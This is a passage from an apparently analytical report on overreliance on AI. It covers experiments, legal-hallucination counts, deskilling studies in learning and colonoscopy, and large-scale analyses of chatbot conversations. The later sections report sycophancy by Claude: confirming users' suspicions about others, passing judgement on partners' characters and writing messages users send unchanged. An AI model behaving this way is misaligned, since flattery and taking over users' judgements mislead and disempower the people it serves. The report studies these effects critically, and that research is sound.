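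The doctors who received the faulty recommendations averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Since the recommendations were wrong in only half of their cases, the drop on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

An important limitation of the trial is that it had no group of doctors working without AI. The comparison group received good recommendations, so part of the 14-point difference may come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects, as the group who worked alone did for Shaw and Nave. The trial was also small, and it used written cases, so doctors could not re-examine a patient later. Still, its results give little reason to expect that expertise and a training course will be enough to prevent overreliance.

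### Invented citations in court

In experiments, researchers plant the errors and nobody is harmed, but court records contain real cases. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Judge P. Kevin Castel of New York sanctioned lawyers in 2023 who had cited six invented cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in spring 2025 to find out whether they were a real problem. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

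Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the same database. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes the problem as accelerating, because American courts had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Robert reports a decline, because the worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Both can be right, because Legal Reader compares 2026 with 2025, while Robert compares quarters within 2026.

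The fall may also partly reflect delays in adding cases to the database. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the total at only 690 in mid-December 2025. Most likely, a couple of hundred older cases entered the database later. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

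The rate of overreliance is the share of AI-assisted filings in which someone left an invented citation. The count alone can't give that rate, because nobody knows how many filings are prepared with AI. If lawyers and litigants prepared a million filings with AI in one year and three million in the next, and courts caught 1,000 and then 1,200 with invented cases, the count would rise by 20% but the rate would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500. AI use is in fact growing quickly. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at American law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

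The database also undercounts false citations, because Charlotin tracks court decisions. It misses citations that nobody notices or that a lawyer withdraws before the judge rules on them. An analysis of American lawyers' cases by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned in open court about hallucinations in his brief, because there was no written opinion yet. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get.

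Charlotin thinks there are relatively few cases, and he credits the decline mainly to better models and tools. If he is right about the cause, lawyers may be checking no more than before. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates don't measure how often people accept the errors, and the tools tested are already old.

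Better models may also leave errors that are harder to catch. An invented case is easy to expose because anyone can search for it and find nothing. Hicks lists mistakes that such a search would not reveal, such as citing a real case for a point it does not make, citing a decision that a higher court has set aside, or making a concession that the client did not need to make. Legal Reader summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases and 26% were misdescriptions of real ones. If misdescriptions are increasing but going unnoticed, the number of recorded errors could fall while overreliance stays the same.

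Courts are, if anything, unusually good at catching errors that people have accepted from AI, because every brief has an opponent who wants to find something wrong with it. Nobody has that role when a man takes the wrong cold remedy on an AI's advice. His mistake would be recorded only if a doctor asked what he had taken and why, and wrote down the answer.

### What makes people accept less

The simplest remedy is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, but it seems to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people deal with wrong output and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard ChatGPT warning followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not. One would expect this if people already know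 that chatbots make mistakes, because a general warning does not identify which answers are wrong.

Telling people where a system fails works better. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong and became better at catching its errors in three tasks. But someone has to know the pattern of errors first, and for a general chatbot that pattern changes with every new model.

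Expressing uncertainty within a single answer can have a similar effect. Welzel and Vincent describe an experiment in which people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if it began with words like "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the phrasing. Hedging can only improve decisions if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, since hedging every answer would amount to a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues report some encouraging evidence that when a model's explanations matched its internal confidence, people's confidence in its answers came closer to its accuracy.

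In the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers that cited sources, but explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Answers with explanations also seemed better to people and led them to ask fewer follow-up questions. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete. If a chatbot links to the leaflet for the blood-pressure tablets, the man can read the warning in a minute. An explanation of how the two medicines supposedly work together gives him more to read without helping him tell whether it is true.

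Some explanations do reduce overreliance. Welzel and Vincent discuss work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who had people solve mazes with an AI's help. They found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than working out the solution. A highlighted route through a maze is easy to check by eye, but few explanations of medical or legal questions are that easy to check. Sources have limits too, because a language model can invent them and people have to open them. The lawyers in *Mata* had citations but did not look them up.

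Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Shortening answers is therefore one of the few remedies that would have no downside for the user, at least when the longer answer adds no information.

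Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Steps that do this, called cognitive forcing functions, include having people commit to their own decision first or hiding the AI's suggestion until they ask for it. Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps on decisions about nutrition and found that they reduced overreliance. However, Welzel and Vincent point out that they often reduce usability and satisfaction too, and Liu and colleagues add that they take mental effort and can lead to underreliance. Companies that sell chatbots have a reason not to adopt features that make customers like the product less.

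Measures other than forcing functions also risk causing underreliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people solve law-school admission questions and estimation problems with advice from a language model. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. These measures reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice.

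By that standard, the money and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment had an impressive effect, raising rejection of wrong answers by 22 points without reducing acceptance of right ones. They are hard to copy, though, because telling users immediately whether an answer was right requires someone who already knows, and the user could ask that person instead of the chatbot. Such feedback could work in training that uses old cases with known outcomes, much like the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose.

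### Good advice that people ignore

People also make many mistakes by not using correct AI answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants got 29% of the puzzles wrong even when the chatbot had the right answer, mostly because they had not consulted it. They could not have known that the answer would be right, so this doesn't prove bad judgement. But a designer who looked only at the wrong answers people accepted would miss these mistakes.

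Experiments in medicine have found the same kind of loss. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, which is no real difference. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. GPT-4 is now several generations old. The comparison is also not quite fair to the doctors, because the researchers wrote careful instructions for the model when it worked alone, so some of the doctors may never have seen its best answers.

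Members of the public do no better. Blanchard and colleagues cite a later experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of an illness and had to say what it might be and what to do about it. The language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they received the full description directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, and were no more accurate than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Users often gave the model only part of the description, and they also failed to pick up correct suggestions it made. Neither problem is overreliance, and a campaign against overreliance could make users even less likely to pick up correct suggestions.

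*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

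This pattern makes sense if people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it, while people who are worse than the AI cannot. The formula from Schemmer and colleagues shows that when the AI is better than the person, the person can lower its score only by overruling its good advice. So the shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found in those cases comes mostly from underreliance, or from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

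The experiments in their analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and few used language models. Most showed people a simpler AI's prediction and asked them to make a choice. Models have improved much since then, so there are now more tasks on which the AI is better and a person's corrections tend to do harm. This doesn't mean people should stop correcting the AI, because an average over many tasks hides the few on which the person has information the model lacks, such as how a patient looked when she walked in.

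### How common and how costly

When people consult a chatbot and it gives a wrong answer, they usually accept it. Experimenters have found this with puzzles, and something similar with doctors. Financial incentives and feedback reduce the effect but don't come close to eliminating it. These experiments can't show how often people accept wrong answers in ordinary life, because that also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, and experimenters who plant errors set that rate artificially. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, for example, the chatbot was wrong half the time.

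Even so, people who had the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles in the first experiment, where its right and wrong answers were equally common, compared with 46% for those who worked alone. They did better because, per 100 consultations, right answers added about 46 correct solutions and wrong answers removed about 27.

If the chatbot had been right 98% of the time and people had reacted to its answers in the same way, every 100 consultations would have added about 45 correct solutions and removed about half of one. Consulting it would then have been worthwhile unless a lost solution did more than 80 times as much harm as a gained one did good. That ratio is absurd for puzzles but not for the man with the tablets, because a right answer saves him a phone call to the pharmacist and a wrong one can put him in hospital. The calculation is also optimistic, because people who meet an error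 only once in fifty questions may stop looking for errors, and each one would then do more damage than it did in an experiment where half the answers were wrong.

Court penalties for AI-generated errors can vary widely. Legal Reader puts the recorded fines at a little over $1.15 million, or about $1,000 for each of the 1,100 American cases in the same count. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes a much more expensive case, a trademark dispute in New York. The defendant's lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had put it through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After the judge demanded an explanation, he filed two more documents with false citations. She ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs and entered judgment against his client, who lost without a trial.

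## Effects of regular AI use on learning and skill

In the experiments and court cases above, wrong answers caused the harm. But an AI that is never wrong could still harm its users if using it makes them less capable. People who worry about this often conflate three claims that each need different evidence.

One claim is that people learn less when they use AI. To test it, researchers need to recruit people who don't yet have a skill, randomly assign some of them to practise with AI, and then test everyone without it. Another claim is deskilling, that people lose abilities they already had. To test that, researchers need to measure how well skilled people work unaided before they get AI and long afterwards, and compare them with a similar group who never get it, because performance can change for other reasons. A third claim is that people become less willing to try on their own. Researchers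 would have to compare the effort of people with equal ability, since test scores don't show whether a person didn't want to try a problem or couldn't do it.

### Learning with and without AI

Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. It ran in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students did practice problems and then took a test without AI. Some practised with only their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model but gave hints instead of answers.

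Students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test (about 50 out of 100 if students without AI had averaged 60). KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test than students without AI. The hints therefore seem to have prevented the harm without adding any learning. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both chatbots were very successful.

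AI help can increase learning when the alternative is no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a maths experiment with 274 people, those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Human-written hints did about as well as ChatGPT's. The Turkish students without AI had a textbook, so GPT Base was compared with some help rather than none.

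Adults learning at work show a similar loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

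Programmers who had the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, according to Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin. Those without it averaged about 65%. (Anthropic's summary gives 67%, but Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The assistant also did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

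Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check code and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
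| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, slightly above the programmers without AI. This suggests that people can use AI without learning less if they ask it to help them understand. But the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who already grasped the underlying ideas may have been more likely to ask about concepts.

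A more plausible lesson is that people learn from their own mistakes. The typical programmer working without AI ran into three errors, while the typical programmer using it ran into one. The two groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding faults in code. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, similarly links weaker learning to help that replaces people's own reasoning.

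### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Most of the direct evidence on deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves.

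*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI in colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compares only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the introduction and three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

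A before-and-after comparison cannot show what the rate would have been in early 2022 without the AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they could not adjust for changes they had not measured. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The actual increase was probably larger, because the later figure leaves out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived.

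Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. This seems right, because they were still getting practice from hundreds of examinations without AI. They may have come to expect the AI to point things out and looked less carefully when it was off. That would still be bad for patients, but easier to reverse than a lost skill.

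Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The study counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

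| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods, but the result for the experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

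Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once the AI is gone. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. Both studies may have missed some deskilling, because doctors can improve with experience over such long periods, and that improvement would hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A trial that randomly assigned centres to work with or without AI, and later tested all their doctors unaided, would be much more informative than another before-and-after comparison.

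### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues tested whether people give up more easily after using AI. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who tracked clicks and pasting.) The researchers recruited 1,222 people online for two experiments with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-5 beside the problems, preloaded with the answers to the fraction problems. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem at any time.

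| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved (after AI / no AI) | Skipped (after AI / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with a few exclusions for inattention, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more of the weakest participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment instead used a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The reading experiment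 did find significantly more skipping.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, whereas people who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm is concentrated among people who ask for answers, though they note that this comparison may not be causal. Their own data give good reason for doubt, because the 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% for those who never had it. AI use can't explain that difference, since neither group had used it. The people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more motivated, and those who asked for answers may have been less so.

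More skipping is also only weak evidence that participants with AI were less persistent. They had practised less, so some may have skipped problems because they found them harder. Others may have been annoyed at losing the help, and they had little reason to continue because their pay did not depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and deprive people of the chance to discover what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test either.

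Liu and colleagues only asked participants in the no-AI group not to use AI, so some may have used it anyway. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the no-AI group used AI. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Brain recordings of essay writers

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people with scalp electrodes while they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, those who wrote with ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity in brain networks involved in memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling them. Kosmyna and colleagues called this reduced mental engagement "cognitive debt".

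Most of this is unsurprising if ChatGPT did much of the writing. Participants' brains would presumably be less active, but that doesn't show that they had lost the ability to write. People also have trouble remembering sentences they didn't write. The more relevant finding is that ChatGPT users were still less engaged when they later wrote without it. But *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants remained in that last session.

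In a comment on Kosmyna's paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. They also question whether other researchers could reproduce the analysis, and say parts of the procedure are unclear. Too few people took part in the last session of Kosmyna's study for it to show that using ChatGPT causes a lasting decline in anyone's ability to write or think.

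### Longer periods

Regular use suggests months or years, but most experiments last an afternoon or less. Liu and colleagues' sessions took about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's took at most 75 minutes, including the quiz. These experiments show that people perform worse immediately after AI help ends, but not whether they catch up the next day or fall further behind with each month of use.

Some evidence covers longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which university students who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting drop in performance. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve and did worse on later supervised questions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive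 programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to teams for elite contests. The cause is again uncertain, because people who are struggling to improve may turn to AI more.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people use AI. Companies have usage data on that scale, but the data don't record what people learned. For example, a company can see that a student asked for 50 solutions, but not whether she could have solved another problem herself.

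### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill is not always harmful, as the earlier example of GPS showed. One argument is that the loss matters only if people still need the skill, for instance to check the AI's work, to manage when the AI fails, or to learn something else. How much it matters then depends on how often those situations arise and how much damage a person without the skill would do in them.

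Shen and Tamkin designed their quiz to test whether programmers could read code, find faults and understand the concepts, because people need these abilities to check code written by AI. They did not test writing code, since anyone can easily look up the exact wording of a command. The loss they found therefore matters for as long as people check code written by AI. But a programmer who failed to learn Trio in half an hour can learn it later. It would be more worrying if years of working with AI left her unable to find faults in any code, but the trial could not test this.

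The Turkish students need to understand the maths, even if they will seldom have to solve those particular problems without a machine. Later maths builds on that understanding, and without it they can't tell whether an AI's answer to a harder problem makes sense. Liu and colleagues make the same point about fractions and algebra. For Kosmyna's essay writers, how much the loss matters depends on why they are writing. Someone who uses ChatGPT for a routine letter loses little by forgetting what it said, but a student who has it write her essay misses the thinking the essay was meant to prompt. A loss of persistence would matter in almost every case, because people need persistence to learn other skills, but the evidence so far covers only a few minutes.

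In colonoscopy, doctors need to find adenomas unaided when the AI is off or misses something. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A centre might start at 28.4%, as in Poland, and rise to 36.5% with AI on, but fall to 22.4% with AI off because its doctors have become used to AI. It would still find adenomas in more patients overall than before AI if it used AI in at least 43% of examinations.

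This may be too optimistic. If the doctors in those trials also became less careful without AI, part of the 8.1 points came from their worse performance in the comparison group. In the worst case, AI would add 8.1 points to the reduced rate of 22.4%, for a total of 30.5%, and the centre would have to use it in about 74% of examinations to break even. Patients examined without AI would be worse off either way. The harm to them may be smaller than the fall in detection suggests, because the average number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed in Poland (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a decline.

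## Reliance on AI for personal decisions and emotional support

Researchers can count the results of maths tests and colonoscopies, but it is much harder to tell whether a woman who asks a chatbot if she should give up her job to care for her father is better or worse off for asking. They have therefore mostly looked for warning signs, such as chatbots that flatter users or decide for them, and users who say they can't cope without a chatbot.

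### Rating 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of this kind, examined a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of situational disempowerment (false beliefs, value judgements that are not one's own, or actions at odds with one's values).

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

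The first scale is for reality distortion, which is severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information. The second is for value judgement distortion, where users hand over moral judgements. A user who asks Claude to tell them if they are a good person might get a moderate rating, and one who says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance a severe one. The third is for action distortion, where users hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a former partner. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

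| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are per conversation, not per person. Someone who had 100 conversations a year would have about a 7% chance of at least one case of severe reality distortion if cases occurred at random. They almost certainly don't, so the cases probably involve fewer people who each have several. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily, but the 100 million is an assumption, and other chatbots may have different rates from Claude.

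To validate the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on the three scales and on four related ones. Opus's rating matched the person's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough to show which topics carry more risk, but not to establish the rate of something as rare as severe reality distortion, which Opus identified in about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those it rated. If Opus wrongly gave this rating to 1 in 100 harmless conversations, errors alone could explain nearly all of these cases, and 50 conversations are too few to rule that out. A separate test found errors in the other direction, with the small model discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

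### Potential and actual disempowerment

The ratings measure potential because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or what they did next. Suppose a man asks Claude to write a difficult message to his sister and sends it unchanged. The conversation could get the same rating whether the message said what he meant better than he could have, or was colder than he intended and he regretted it the next day.

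Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that potential distortion had actually occurred, such as users who acted on a false belief or later said of a message they had sent, "it wasn't me". They found these signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100), for action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), and for value judgements in none. They consider these rates a lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it. This is plausible, but they had only a handful of clear examples to test their classifiers on, so false positives could have raised the rates.

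### Personal topics and vulnerable users

Moderate or severe potential was concentrated in personal topics. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

Reality distortion came mostly from sycophancy rather than invented facts. A user would bring a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build on it and ask for more confirmation. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling, which Claude is badly placed to know because it hears only one side. In the value judgement cases, it often judged people's characters, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". In the action cases, it typically wrote complete messages for users to send.

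Users usually asked Claude for these responses. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily give up their judgement and that Claude obliges rather than redirecting them. This seems accurate, but it does little to establish who is responsible, because Anthropic trains Claude and can influence how readily it obliges.

The four related scales cover circumstances that might make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment to Claude in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500, and extreme deference to Claude as an authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with these circumstances. However, Opus assigned all the ratings for a conversation from the same transcript, so a user's dramatic writing style might have raised the ratings on several scales at once.

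### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

They could not establish why the rate rose. The rise began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued for months, whereas a new model would probably have caused a sudden jump. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes it less likely that the models alone caused the rise. Personal topics became more common, but the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

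The rise could also come from changes in which conversations people choose to rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying. If Claude then makes fewer ordinary mistakes and users submit 300 fewer ratings complaining about them, the worrying share rises from 5% to about 7% without any increase in worrying conversations.

### User approval and the preference-model test

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential on all three scales. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, partly because expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify these cases. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still approved more often than average. A developer that relied on complaints to find such cases would miss many of them.

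Training models on users' approval might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, the kind of model that supplies the reward during training. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, and kept 360 that were especially likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers for each of these, and the preference model picked the best from larger and larger sets of them. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, their share among its picks should have grown as the sets grew.

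The share hardly changed, which suggests that training with this preference model would neither worsen the problem much nor solve it. The preference model was trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, so training on raw approval ratings might still have a worse effect. The test also used artificial conversations, and the model that judged which answers were disempowering did so inconsistently.

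Anthropic has an interest in finding that its product seldom harms people. Two of the study's four authors worked there at the time, its own models rated the conversations, and outsiders cannot check the private data. But the researchers published their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis, and the results on approval and the rise over time do not flatter Anthropic. A bigger problem is that the study examined single conversations with one general-purpose chatbot. It could not track users across conversations, and products designed as companions may have much higher rates.

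### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that followed people for 28 days. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Some used text, some a neutral voice and some a more expressive, "engaging" voice. The researchers also assigned each participant to discuss personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, to discuss non-personal topics, or to choose their own. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

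These assignments made little difference. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those assigned either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those assigned text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The largest of these differences was about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

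Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. They spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore undoes part of the random assignment. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking, this comparison would hide that harm.

The trial also cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one, because every participant used one. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial, and the rest may have reacted differently.

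### Heavy use

The best-known finding from this research is a correlation. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reported that the people with the worst outcomes were those who used ChatGPT the most. That is accurate, but readers could easily conclude that heavy use caused the bad outcomes.

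Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to heavy use, and lonely people may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely. The researchers adjusted for participants' initial loneliness, which helps, but they could not adjust for everything that happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The researchers also first measured emotional dependence and problematic use after a week of chatbot use, so they would have missed any effect in the first few days.

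In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to detect signs of emotion, such as affection or requests for support. They also collected 4,076 survey responses. Most conversations had little emotional content. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most people rarely or never showed any given sign. Only about a tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few showed them in more than half of their conversations.

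Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users over time. Most showed little change or became less emotional in their conversations, while a small group became more emotional. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy users generally become emotionally reliant, though it is unclear from the study whether the chatbot or something else in their lives caused the change in the small group.

### How many people show emotional reliance

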